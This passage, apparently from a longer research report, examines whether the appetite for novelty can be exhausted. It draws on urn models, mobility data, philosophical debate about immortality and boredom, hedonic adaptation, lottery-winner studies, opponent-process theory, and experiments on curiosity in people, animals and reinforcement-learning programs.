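The states discussed so far existed before the agent found them, but one discovery often makes others possible. Someone who hears a song they like may look for the singer's other songs, which they would otherwise never have come across. The biologist Stuart Kauffman called the set of things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible", and argued that it expands whenever something new appears.

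Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It uses an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour is a thing someone might encounter. At the start, every ball has a different colour. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, so that familiar things become more likely to come up again.
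3. If that colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls in brand-new colours.

Suppose ρ is 2, ν is 1 and the urn starts with one red ball and one blue. The first draw is red. The red ball goes back with two more reds, and because red was new, one green ball and one yellow ball go in too. The urn now holds six balls, three of them in colours that haven't come up, so the chance of a novelty on the next draw is 3 in 6. If the next draw is red again, two more reds go in and the chance falls to 3 in 8. If green then comes up, two more greens and two balls in new colours go in, and the chance becomes 4 in 12.

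Every draw adds familiar balls and every novelty adds unfamiliar ones, so how fast the number of colours seen grows depends on whether ν or ρ is larger. If ν is less than ρ, the number seen after *t* draws grows as *t* to the power ν/ρ, which is the square root of *t* with the numbers above. If ν equals ρ, it grows as *t*/log *t*. If ν is greater than ρ, it grows in proportion to *t*.

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts this with an older model, Hoppe's urn, in which new colours appear but one novelty does not lead to another. In its simplest version, the chance that the *n*th draw brings a new colour is 1/*n*. The expected number of colours after *n* draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*, the same slowly growing sum as before.

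| Model | Number of colours grows as | Increase from 10,000 to 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Hoppe's urn | log *t* | about 1.5 times |
| Triggering, ν = 1 and ρ = 2 | √*t* | 10 times |
| Triggering, ν = ρ | *t*/log *t* | about 67 times |
| Triggering, ν greater than ρ | *t* | 100 times |

The number of colours grows without limit in all four, even where the rate of novelty falls towards zero.

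Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of the different words in books, the different songs and artists played on the music site Last.fm, the pages Wikipedia contributors edited for the first time, and the labels people attached to web pages. In each case the number of different items grew as a power of the total, with exponents from 0.45 for words to 0.78 for labels. The exponent for songs was 0.68, so ten times as many plays included roughly five times as many different songs. Since every exponent is below 1, the records resemble an urn in which repetition outweighs triggering.

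An exponent below 1 doesn't prove that one novelty triggers another, so Tria and colleagues looked at timing. Songs by the same artist were more tightly clustered than when the researchers shuffled the order of plays at random. The basic urn doesn't produce such clusters, so they added a version in which each draw favours colours related to the last one. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe the possibilities that a listener didn't take up. The clusters might also come from a listener's mood rather than from one song leading to the next.

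The urn model also assumes an unlimited supply of new colours. In a cube that holds 1,000 distinguishable states, discoveries can change the order in which an agent finds the states but can't add a 1,001st. Triggering creates an unlimited supply only if some discoveries extend the agent's reach or sharpen its senses, as some do. Tria and colleagues mention that people couldn't share video over the internet when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. Faster connections let users reach states that earlier users couldn't.

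### New places and familiar places

Song, Koren and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the scaling properties of human mobility*, measured how quickly people come across new places by tracking which tower carried each call from 3 million phone users over a year. The number of different places grew as time to the power 0.6, so people visited roughly four times as many different places in ten times as long.

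They explain this with two rules. When a person who has visited *S* places moves, the chance of going somewhere new is about 0.6 × *S*^−0.21. Otherwise the person returns to an old place, choosing each one with a probability proportional to the number of earlier visits to it. By the first rule, a person who has visited 10 places goes somewhere new on 37 percent of moves, compared with 23 percent after 100 places and 14 percent after 1,000. The percentage keeps falling but never reaches zero. These are averages, and *One rule does not fit all* (2024) measures how far each individual departs from the rule for returning.

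Song and colleagues suggest that people gradually use up the unvisited places near home and work, so the slowdown need not mean that their appetite for new places is fading. The country as a whole was nowhere near running out of new places, since they estimate that its limited number of towers would not hold anyone back for about 10,000 years.

Phone-tower records also limit what counts as a new place. A tower may cover several kilometres, so a new café under the same tower isn't counted. Alessandretti, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility*, used a finer rule and counted any spot where a person stopped for more than ten minutes. They studied about 40,000 people in four groups for 10 to 24 months and found exponents from 0.63 to 0.76, so the slowdown remained under this finer definition.

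They also counted familiar places, meaning those a person had visited at least twice and for more than ten minutes a week on average over the previous twenty weeks. People typically had about 25, and that number stayed constant. Between 7 and 20 percent of newly discovered places became familiar, and people dropped old ones at about the same rate. A shortage of time doesn't fully explain the number, because it rose when the researchers shuffled the days in each person's record.

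So the number of places in a person's life at any one time can be limited while the total number they have visited keeps growing. But these records cover a year or two, and people go to new places for many reasons besides novelty, such as a dentist's appointment, so the records can't show that people would want new places forever.

### Immortality and boredom

Philosophers have considered what would happen with unlimited time. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams discusses a character from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos takes an elixir that keeps her at the age of 42 for 300 years. By then everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that anyone would end up the same way, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

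1. A person has a reason to go on living only if they have desires that give them one. Williams called these *categorical* desires. Wanting to finish a novel can be a reason to live, but wanting a comfortable bed usually isn't, because it only matters to someone who is going to be alive anyway.
2. A person deciding whether to live forever can look forward to a future life only if its desires are suitably related to their present character.
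3. A fixed character finds only a limited range of things worthwhile, and in an endless life the person would exhaust them.
4. The person would then be bored and have no reason to continue.

Williams predicts what this report calls aggregate satiation. Things would keep happening to Makropulos, but none of them would be new in a way that matters to someone like her.

**A fixed character.** One reply is that people change. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, consider an immortal who decides at regular intervals whether to continue, and whose desires have shifted a little each time. This person would always have something to look forward to, even if they eventually had nothing in common with who they were at the start. Tanyi and Karlander still side with Williams. They argue that a person's character includes limits on what they can bring themselves to do, and that only an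 upheaval like a religious conversion could remove those limits, which would break the link with the earlier self.

They admit it is unclear how rigid these limits are. A few fixed limits also seem compatible with endless change in everything else. A change of character also changes what counts as new. For example, someone who takes up mathematics at 400 will see differences between proofs that used to look alike.

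**A limited supply.** Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, accuse Williams and others of picturing life as a library with a finite number of books. They argue that new diseases will need cures, and that people will keep writing novels faster than anyone can read them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had anticipated this reply, writing that after a billion works of art there would still be some that a person hadn't seen, but they would not be new "in a way that can still engage you afresh". The same is true of the recoloured video game. Both sides agree that the supply of different paintings is endless, but they disagree about how different a painting has to be to count as new.

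Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that Kagan treats a painting as a source of information that a viewer can use up, when much of its value lies in the experience of looking at it. They may be right, but that would mean the value of art depends less on novelty, not that novelty is endless.

Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, points out that each person's own library is what matters. Gorman imagines someone who wants to share a grandmother's passion for opera but can't take an interest in it, even after listening repeatedly. A musician who wants to master every instrument could keep inventing new ones, but eventually they might not be different enough to be interesting. Gorman's most promising example is a painter who always wants to paint their best picture yet. Each success raises the standard, so the project need never end, though nobody knows whether a human being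 could stay interested in it forever.

Tanyi and Karlander think curiosity is the best answer to Williams, because nobody can satisfy the desire for knowledge. They borrow the philosopher Neil Levy's idea that people develop the tools for understanding new knowledge as they go, so they can't picture complete knowledge. This would keep an immortal from being discouraged by foreseeing the end of learning, but it doesn't show that learning has no end. An agent with only 10 bits to learn will run out even if it can't imagine knowing all 10. Tanyi and Karlander's argument is stronger for what they call observational curiosity, the wish to see what happens next, which can last as long as things keep happening that people can't foresee.

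**Experiences that don't wear out.** In a 1994 article, John Martin Fischer distinguished self-exhausting pleasures, which a person has no wish to repeat, from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain to overcome a fear of heights might want to do it only once. Good meals, music and sex can be as welcome the thousandth time as the tenth, if they don't come too close together. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years.

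This fits what is known about local satiation, which partly wears off with time. Gorman objects that pleasure isn't enough, because boredom depends on whether a person finds anything worthwhile to do, and someone bored in this way may stop enjoying meals too. Even if Fischer is right, repeatable pleasures are a reason to live that doesn't involve novelty, so a person could run out of new things and still want to live another thousand years.

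**Two kinds of boredom.** In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) accept that a person with unchanging desires would often be bored, but they distinguish two kinds of boredom. *Situational* boredom is tedium with a particular experience that has become repetitive, while *habitual* boredom is a loss of interest in life itself. They argue that Williams gives reasons to expect situational boredom but draws a conclusion that would follow only from habitual boredom. That inference resembles the mistaken step from tiring of each state to tiring of all states.

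Tanyi and Karlander reply that, for Williams, boredom matters mainly as a reaction to a life with nothing left to pursue, which would be impoverished however it felt. This answers the objection about feelings, but it leaves the argument depending entirely on the claim that a person would run out of things to pursue.

**Forgetting.** The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes in *goldfish pool immortality* (2014) that an immortal with a human brain could fit only so much memory into eighty billion neurons, so even an experience like meeting someone for the first time would eventually become repeatable. Belshaw (2015) similarly argues in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination* that boredom requires a powerful memory. *Against the Tedium of Immortality* adds that desires often return after long enough, even if the person remembers satisfying them.

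An agent that forgets doesn't need an endless supply of new states. Suppose it remembers only the last 100 states it visited. In a world of 101 states, it can repeat the same circuit forever and each state will seem new when it arrives. An agent with a larger memory needs a larger world, but any fixed memory has a limit. A one-terabyte disk can record visits to eight trillion states, using one bit for each. By the distance rule, with differences of 0.1, a cube with sides of length 2,000 would contain that many. In a larger cube, an agent using this disk would eventually have to start forgetting where it had been.

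Alessandretti and colleagues found something like this in their data on movement. The model of Song and colleagues couldn't explain why people abandon familiar places until it was changed so that only recent visits affected where a person went next.

Gorman doubts that forgetting would work so neatly for people. Because memory is selective, an immortal might retain exactly the experiences they most needed to forget, just as most people remember their graduation better than an ordinary day a week or two later. A person who knew they had mastered chess a thousand years earlier might also see no point in mastering it again. A pill that erased even the knowledge of having forgotten would remove this sense of futility. But it might also cut the person off from their past so thoroughly that someone deciding whether to live forever could ask whether the person enjoying chess would still be them.

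## Hedonic adaptation and the search for stronger thrills

Feelings about an event can fade while the memory of it stays sharp. Someone promoted in January may be delighted for weeks but barely think about the promotion by December. Psychologists call this *hedonic adaptation*, the return of feelings towards their usual level after a good or bad change. People often take it as proof that nobody can have enough, since we stop enjoying each gain and start looking for the next.

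The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell made an argument of this kind in 1971, describing a *hedonic treadmill*. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) reports that they compared it to the way people stop noticing a smell. Their theory also needed the claim that people keep chasing happiness because they wrongly believe the next success or relationship will bring more of it. Fading pleasure alone wouldn't explain why people keep trying, since a worker who noticed that every promotion stopped mattering within a year might sensibly stop applying for them.

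### What a treadmill would require

In a later version of the theory, from 1975, Brickman assumed that people compare their lives with their own recent past. Under that assumption, the same life can seem good or bad depending on what came before it (Replication Index, 2026).

In a simple model of adaptation, a person's feeling each year is their salary (in thousands) minus the salary they are used to, which moves halfway towards their actual salary every year. Suppose they are used to 30 and get a raise to 40.

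| Year | Feeling after a single raise to 40 | Salary needed to keep the feeling at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 55 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 85 |

Each year the accustomed salary moves by half of that year's feeling, so the feelings over any number of years add up to twice its net change. A single raise from 30 to 40 is worth at most 20 points, however long the person keeps the job. If the person starts out accustomed to 30 and the salary never goes above 100, the total can't exceed 140 points, and over a very long life the yearly average approaches zero.

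Under this theory, anyone who wants to stay a fixed amount above neutral has to earn more every year, indefinitely. This is as close as hedonic adaptation comes to implying escalation, and it assumes that the person won't settle for feeling neutral and that adaptation is complete. If adaptation removed only 80 percent of each gain, the raise to 40 would leave 2 points a year for life, with no further raises.

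### Lottery winners

The classic evidence for complete adaptation comes from Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group. The winners, who had won between a month and a year and a half earlier, weren't significantly happier than the comparison group and took less pleasure in everyday events such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke.

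With 22 winners and a comparison group of similar size, a difference in happiness would have to exceed about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a smaller but real benefit. It also relied on people's memories of how happy they had been before, which are much less reliable than measurements taken at the time.

The paralysed group provided weaker evidence of adaptation than is often assumed. Diener and colleagues recalculated the figures and found that this group was about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference. The accident victims could have been much less happy than before their accidents, even though many readers were impressed that they weren't miserable.

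Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini had a far better test in Sweden, where they could compare people who had the same chance of winning a lottery but won different amounts. About 3,300 people replied to their survey, between 5 and 22 years after their draw, and the invitation didn't mention the lottery (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020, *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits*). Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, roughly $230,000.

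More than a decade later, the large-prize winners were still more satisfied with their lives, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. They reported being slightly happier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lindqvist suggests that people asked about happiness report how they feel at the moment, while satisfaction depends more on having what they think they can demand of life. If so, winners may adapt in mood but remain more satisfied with their lives.

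Winners were more satisfied with their finances, but not with their health or their friends and family. Each $100,000 won raised financial satisfaction by 0.067 standard deviations. The 1978 study was very unlikely to detect an effect that small.

Östling and colleagues report that the winners worked a little less and spread their spending over many years. People who only wanted more after each gain would have had little reason to cut back on work.

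German data show a similar pattern. *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, by Oswald and Winkelmann, found that lottery winners became more satisfied with their incomes, and Money (2019) reports that their overall life satisfaction rose too.

### Marriage, bereavement and disability

Adaptation seems to vary a good deal between kinds of change. Diener and colleagues describe a long-running German survey in which marriage gave people a short-lived lift. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their former satisfaction, and people who divorced or lost their jobs also reported lasting changes in satisfaction. Another study followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those certified as completely disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied, with little sign of recovery.

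Researchers still disagree about which life events have lasting effects on well-being. *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* (2019) maintains that the effects of divorce, childbirth and a change of job usually disappear within a year. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) lists marriage among the events that can change well-being permanently.

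But it is no longer plausible that people adapt completely to everything. In the German survey, about a quarter of people moved significantly away from their original level of satisfaction over 17 years. Most people also report feeling better than neutral, in places as different as Greenland and the Maasai lands of East Africa. Under the salary model, they could keep feeling that way only if their circumstances kept improving.

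### Dissatisfaction as a reason to explore

Adaptation may be common because it is useful. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this idea with reinforcement learning programs. They built each program's reward from up to three ingredients:

- the reward from the task itself, such as 1 for finding food
- the task reward minus what the program had come to expect from that action, which makes a repeated success feel ordinary
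- the task reward minus a standard, or aspiration level, set by the experimenters

They then searched for the mixture and the standard that earned the most task reward.

A corridor of four squares shows how the third ingredient works. The last square holds food, the others are worth nothing, and the standard is 0.95. A program that uses only this ingredient receives 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 in the first square, so it rates that square below the next one, which it hasn't tried and still rates at 0. It moves on, receives −0.95 again in each empty square, and soon reaches the food. A program rewarded only for the task rates all the empty squares at 0, so it moves back and forth until it finds the food by chance.

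Dissatisfaction here has the same effect as a novelty bonus, because the program rates untried squares above familiar disappointing ones. But it doesn't seek novelty forever. It stays at the food, where it receives 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, because that is better than anything it has learned to expect elsewhere.

In a 7 × 7 grid with walls and hazards, the comparing program collected an average of 2,097 units of food in 2,500 steps, while the program rewarded only for the task collected 1,322. The advantage was greater when the experimenters moved the food every 1,250 steps: over 5,000 steps, the comparing program collected 2,669 units and the task-only program 840. Adding the second ingredient, habituation, raised the comparing program's total to 2,846.

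Habituation helped because the program valued the food square less, so it had less to unlearn and gave up on the square sooner when the food disappeared. With a discount factor of 0.99, a program that receives a reward of 1 at every step comes to value the square at 100. The comparing program values it at 5, and the program that also habituates values it at 1.04.

Dubey and colleagues also found that the best way to change the standard over time depended on the environment. With ten slot machines whose average payouts stayed fixed, the best plan they found raised the standard from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 plays and then kept it there. In a larger grid where food was hard to find, lowering the standard by 10 percent halfway through worked better. A program that kept its original standard began to avoid the food, because eating sent it back to a starting square it had come to rate poorly.

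A standard that rose without limit worked best only when the slot machines' payouts drifted at random. The experimenters raised it by 0.005 at every play, and the program earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for the task-only program and 30,880 for one with a fixed standard. The program with the rising standard also became steadily less satisfied. After 5,000 plays, a standard that started at 1.5 would reach 26.5, while the best of ten such machines would pay only about 11 on average.

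Constant dissatisfaction doesn't necessarily cause constant searching. Among the fixed machines, the best one paid an average of 1, far below the standard of 3.5, so the comparing programs' payouts nearly always fell short. The programs still settled on the best machine most of the time, because subtracting 3.5 from every payout doesn't change which machine is best. Once a program has learned the payouts, going back to the other machines gains it nothing.

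Comparison doesn't always help. When the ten machines paid almost the same, the programs that used comparison earned no more than the task-only program and were less satisfied throughout. When the machines' payouts were fixed and clearly different, a UCB program, which gives a bonus to rarely tried options, beat every program that used comparison.

These simulations show that habituation and rising standards can help an agent learn. They are weaker evidence about people, because the experimenters chose the standards and used the programs' reward to represent happiness. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) found that people's happiness during a learning task depended on how far outcomes differed from the probabilities they had learned, not on the size of the rewards. This fits the idea that expectations affect happiness, but gives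 less support to the idea that people measure every reward against a standard.

### Heroin and parachutes

Direct evidence of escalation has to come from cases in which the same stimulus has less and less effect, and none of this evidence does.

The best-known theory of such cases is that of Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*. They proposed that the brain automatically opposes strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, in the following way:

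1. A stimulus produces a primary reaction, which starts quickly and stops when the stimulus does.
2. The primary reaction sets off an opposing one, which builds up slowly and outlasts the stimulus.
3. At any moment the person feels the difference between the two.
4. With repetition the primary reaction stays about the same, but the opposing reaction becomes faster, stronger and longer. It weakens again if the person stops.

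Suppose a drug produces a primary pleasure of 10, and the opposing reaction at first reaches 3. The user feels a rush of 10 that settles to 7, followed by a mild low of −3 when the drug wears off. After many doses, the opposing reaction reaches 9, so the same dose gives a steady pleasure of 1, followed by a low of −9. To feel 7 again, the user would need a primary pleasure of 16, and the bigger dose would presumably strengthen the opposing reaction further. The numbers are invented, but Solomon and Corbit describe this pattern in opiate users, whose euphoria fades as their craving grows.

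Parachuting starts with an unpleasant feeling, so the theory predicts the opposite result. Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, summarises the psychologist Seymour Epstein's observations of military parachutists. On a first jump, even brave men may yell in terror during the free fall. They land looking stunned, then become talkative and elated for about ten minutes. After many jumps, they are eager beforehand, feel a thrill on the way down, and are exhilarated for two or three hours afterwards. One sport parachutist told Solomon about a high that lasted eight hours.

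If people jump for the exhilaration, repeating the same jump gives them more of what they want. The theory therefore predicts escalation for heroin but not for parachuting. Solomon describes saunas similarly. At first the heat is painful and brings only brief relief when it ends, but a regular bather enjoys an hour or two of well-being afterwards and, under the theory, doesn't need a hotter sauna to get it.

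Parachutists might still seek harder jumps for other reasons. Some may want the fear itself, which does fade. A jumper who has learned that the parachute always opens may also have less to fear. In that case the primary reaction, fear, shrinks, contrary to the theory's assumption, and the exhilaration that depends on it should eventually shrink too. A harder jump would then restore both.

Comparing novice and experienced parachutists can't show whether repeated jumping changes how people respond to it, because the two groups differ in more than experience. Suppose that 20 out of 100 beginners are exhilarated for hours after their first jump, and only those 20 carry on. Everyone with hundreds of jumps will then report hours of exhilaration, even though nobody's response has changed. The comparison could also miss escalation if people who need stronger thrills leave for a more dangerous sport.

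Experiments that follow the same animals over time avoid this problem. Solomon and Corbit describe dogs that received repeated electric shocks. During the first few shocks, a dog's heart rate could rise by 150 beats a minute, then drop to 20 or 30 below normal when the shock ended. After several sessions the rise had almost vanished, but the drop sometimes exceeded 50 beats and lasted up to five minutes, compared with a minute at most at first. Similarly, when researchers repeatedly showed ducklings a moving object that the ducklings treated as their mother and then took it away, their distress calls became more frequent as the session went on.

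These results support the idea that after-reactions grow with repetition. But the experimenters set the strength of the shocks, so the results can't show whether an animal would choose a stronger stimulus. To test escalation in thrill-seekers, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first jump and record what they choose to do next and how they feel about it.

### Losing interest with age

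Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2018) studied more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and found that, on average, sensation seeking peaked at about 19 and then declined. If people generally needed stronger and stronger thrills, we might expect their taste for thrills to keep growing over the years. The decline suggests that most people don't escalate in this way, although a minority may.

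The appetite for milder kinds of novelty also declines with age, in mice as well as people. Shan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline*, gave eight young and eight old mice 20 minutes with either an unfamiliar mouse or an unfamiliar object. Young mice investigated eagerly for the first minute or two, then lost interest. Old mice investigated much less at the start, but by the end both groups were exploring at about the same low rate. So the old mice lacked the initial burst of interest and weren't simply slower or less active.

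The researchers then recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and reward. These neurons normally fire steadily without outside signals. In old mice they fired more slowly, and in one region 7 of the 27 neurons tested didn't fire, compared with 1 of 20 in young mice. Shan and colleagues conclude that this slowdown causes the loss of interest, and suggest that reversing it might help older people stay curious.

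An old mouse that ignores a new object seems to have lost interest because its brain aged, though its behavior looks like aggregate satiation. Aggregate satiation depends on how many new states an agent has already visited, and a laboratory mouse has presumably visited very few. An old mouse and a young one could have met the same number of new things and still differ in how much they wanted the next.

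An appetite that weakens with age may still have no limit in total. Suppose a reader wants one new novel a week, and this appetite halves every ten years. They want 520 novels in the first decade, 260 in the second and 130 in the third, and the total never exceeds 1,040, even if they live forever. If the appetite instead levels off at one novel a year, an immortal reader will eventually want more novels than any library can hold.

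## Whether satisfying curiosity uses it up

Curiosity also rises and falls within an afternoon, and these changes are much easier to study than changes over a lifetime. Psychologists have one theory for why someone who has just learned why the sky is blue might want to know about sunsets next, and another for why that person might be content to stop asking questions for a while.

### Two predictions

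Daniel Berlyne, who made curiosity a serious topic of research in the 1950s and 1960s, thought people and animals prefer a moderate level of arousal. In his account, an unanswered question or a puzzling object raises arousal too far, and finding the answer brings it back down. On this *drive view*, curiosity works like hunger, so satisfying it should reduce it for a time.

Harry Fowler's chapter "Satiation and Curiosity" (1967) attributes an animal's appetite for novelty to satiation with its familiar surroundings. In his account, time in an unchanging place builds up a drive for change, and the prospect of something new gives the animal a way to relieve it.

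Gustafsson, Francoeur and colleagues (2021), in *Visual exploration in adults*, found some support for this in 46 adults, who looked at pictures from one family of fractals or passion flowers and then saw pairs that set this family against a new one. After 25 seconds of the familiar family, they divided their time about equally between the two. After 75 seconds, they looked longer at the new family. When they later rated pictures they had already seen, they gave 5.9 out of 9 to moderately familiar families and 5.1 to the most familiar, which fits Berlyne's idea of a preferred middle level. (For pictures they hadn't seen before, the family made no difference.)

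The *reward-learning view*, which Kou Murayama has developed in most detail, predicts instead that people who get satisfying answers will ask more questions, because a good answer is a reward and rewards strengthen whatever behavior led to them. The answers also show people further gaps in their knowledge.

A rat rewarded with food for pressing a lever will press it again for more of the same food, but people don't ask again for an answer they already have. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* treats this as a key difference between curiosity and other motives, because information that has completely resolved an uncertainty no longer motivates exploration. A good answer can still strengthen the habit of asking other questions.

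A standard formula for learning from reward shows how far the strengthening could go. Suppose a person expects the next answer to be worth 5 out of 10, and after each answer moves this expectation a tenth of the way towards what the answer was worth. If every answer is worth 8, the expectation rises to 5.3 after one answer, 6.95 after ten and 7.98 after fifty, but never passes 8. The person becomes more eager until the expectation matches the quality of the answers, and then stays that eager while the answers remain as good.

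Neither view therefore limits how much curiosity a person can have over a lifetime. If curiosity returns like hunger, as the drive view holds, it can keep returning for life, and the reward-learning view implies that a person never stops wanting the next answer. The two views disagree about the few minutes after curiosity is satisfied, and evidence for the drive view would show only that curiosity needs time to recover.

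Both could also be partly right. Dan, Leshkowitz and colleagues, in *Urges now, interests later*, propose that curiosity combines an urge, which rises and fades quickly, with a fairly stable interest. Learning who won last night's match could end the urge to know but leave an interest in football as strong as before, or stronger.

### Monkeys at a door

At the University of Wisconsin in 1954, Robert Butler and Harry Harlow ran the best-known experiment on how long curiosity lasts. The textbook figure *Brain Maintenance* shows the setup. Monkeys lived in dimly lit quarters and quickly learned to solve puzzles to open a door that looked onto the next room. A toy train on the other side motivated them strongly, more than a bowl of fruit did.

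In "Persistence of Visual Exploration in Monkeys", Butler and Harlow reported that monkeys worked for hours to look at things, with little sign of flagging. If a few dozen looks could satisfy a monkey's curiosity, they should have lost interest much sooner.

But two features of the set-up would have kept the monkeys looking even if their curiosity could be satisfied. A moving train gives a slightly different view each time, so the monkeys may not have had time to tire of it. And after each look, a monkey was back in dim quarters with little to see. If Fowler is right, those quarters restored the drive as fast as the view relieved it. Monkeys with more interesting quarters might have stopped sooner.

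The monkeys' willingness to work shows that a view can act as a reward, as the reward-learning account requires, but not whether seeing one good view made them want the next one more.

### Quiz questions

Yaniv Abir and Daphna Shohamy tested the drive prediction directly against the reward-learning one in people. Their paper, "Learning reinforces curiosity for related information" (2026), was titled *Learning Reinforces Curiosity* as a preprint.

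Abir describes the method in an interview for the Zuckerman Institute's *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026). Online, 5,831 volunteers saw a series of pub-quiz-style questions and some practical tips, such as which snack makes good kindling. They could wait for the answer to each question or skip it, and they rated how satisfying each answer was. The study measured curiosity by how long they were willing to wait.

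People were more curious about later questions after a satisfying answer than after a dissatisfying one, but only when the new question was related in meaning to what they had just learned. Shohamy compares this to following links on the internet, where each satisfying article makes related topics more attractive, and people don't jump at random from medieval history to cell biology.

A satisfying answer seems to make similar questions more appealing, even though it ends curiosity about the question it answers. Food has nearly the opposite effect, since eating one dish also makes similar dishes less appealing.

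In an earlier experiment, reported in *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking* (2022), Abir, Marvin and colleagues gave a similar task to 5,376 Americans in the spring of 2020, with waits of 4 to 16 seconds. A more satisfying answer predicted more waiting on the next question, with a coefficient of 0.10. If that is in log-odds, the usual unit for yes-or-no choices, someone who would otherwise wait half the time would wait about 52.5 percent of the time after an answer one unit more satisfying. Expecting a question to be useful predicted less waiting on the next one (−0.09). Waiting therefore depended on whether the answer beat expectations, as in the formula with the tenths.

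The two papers may not be independent. Johnson reports in *The Intersection of Curiosity and Memory* that Shohamy's lab questioned nearly 6,000 people online between March and May 2020, which is close to both papers' totals. If the volunteers were largely the same, the 2026 paper refines the earlier finding rather than repeating it.

The larger difficulty is that Abir and Shohamy compared satisfying answers with disappointing ones, but neither with no answer. Suppose people would wait for the answers to 60 percent of related questions if they had not just read an answer, 55 percent after a satisfying answer, and 40 percent after a disappointing one. Curiosity would be 15 points higher after a satisfying answer than after a disappointing one, but both answers would have reduced it, and the drive view would be correct. The difference may arise simply because boring answers put people off. An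 experiment could establish the claim in the interview's title, that satisfying our curiosity makes us more curious, not less, only if it also included people who had read no answer.

*Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers?* comes a little closer to such a comparison. People saw 60 trivia questions, half of them twice, with no answer the first time. Leaving a question unanswered did not change how curious they were about it when they saw it again. But the experiment measured curiosity about a repeated question, and the rival predictions are about curiosity about the next new one.

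Waiting is also an imperfect measure of wanting to be told. In one experiment in *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, 24 students could ask for an answer whenever they liked, and they waited longer to ask when they were curious, perhaps because they wanted to work it out themselves. Abir and Shohamy's volunteers could get the answer only by waiting, so their waiting times are easier to interpret. But someone who skips a question may still intend to think about it later.

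The sessions were also short, and the effect of a few answers can't show what a few thousand would do. Similarly, someone who measured hunger only during the first three mouthfuls of a meal might conclude that eating increases it.

Abir's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Human Information Seeking and Exploration* (2024), reports that information that readers found satisfying made them more curious about similar information and less curious about dissimilar information. Fullness could explain the drop in interest in unrelated topics, but it would also lower interest in related ones, which rose. The readers' curiosity seems more likely to have shifted toward related topics than to have been partly used up.

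### Exploring a game with no instructions

A game allows longer exploration than a quiz, and players can look for novelty in their own way. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft. The player moves around a map, gathers wood and stone, builds tools, fights off attackers, and has to eat, drink and sleep. A player who dies starts again on a new random map with nothing.

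The players were 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. After watching a short video about the buttons, they could play for up to 20 minutes, with no score or stated aim. The researchers also trained programs for a million steps each. Some received an intrinsic reward for variety or reaching unfamiliar territory, and others a reward for game achievements, such as making a tool.

Lidayan and colleagues followed two quantities as play went on:

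- *Entropy* here measures the variety of states visited. The formula is the one that measures an agent's uncertainty in bits, applied to how the player's time was spread over states. Equal time in 8 states gives 3 bits, and equal time in 16 gives 4.
- *Empowerment* measures influence over the environment. If four buttons reliably produce four different results, the player's choice controls 2 bits of what happens next, and if every button does nothing, it controls none. The researchers added this up over all the states a player had experienced.

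In both people and programs, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising at a steady rate. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may be the better guide early in exploration, and control later, when a player has seen most states but can still learn how to influence them. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), the version that appeared in November 2026, keeps this result. Unlike the preprint, it finds that a third measure, information gain, is also associated with progress in the game.

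The programs that were rewarded only for staying healthy and unlocking achievements also levelled off, and they had no drive for novelty to satisfy. The levelling is therefore not enough to show that a drive for novelty has been satisfied.

Part of the pattern may come from the measures themselves. A hypothetical player with a constant appetite for novelty might find ten new states every minute, spend equal time in each state found so far, and have 1 bit of control in each.

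| Minutes played | States found | Entropy (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 5.6 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 7.6 | 200 |

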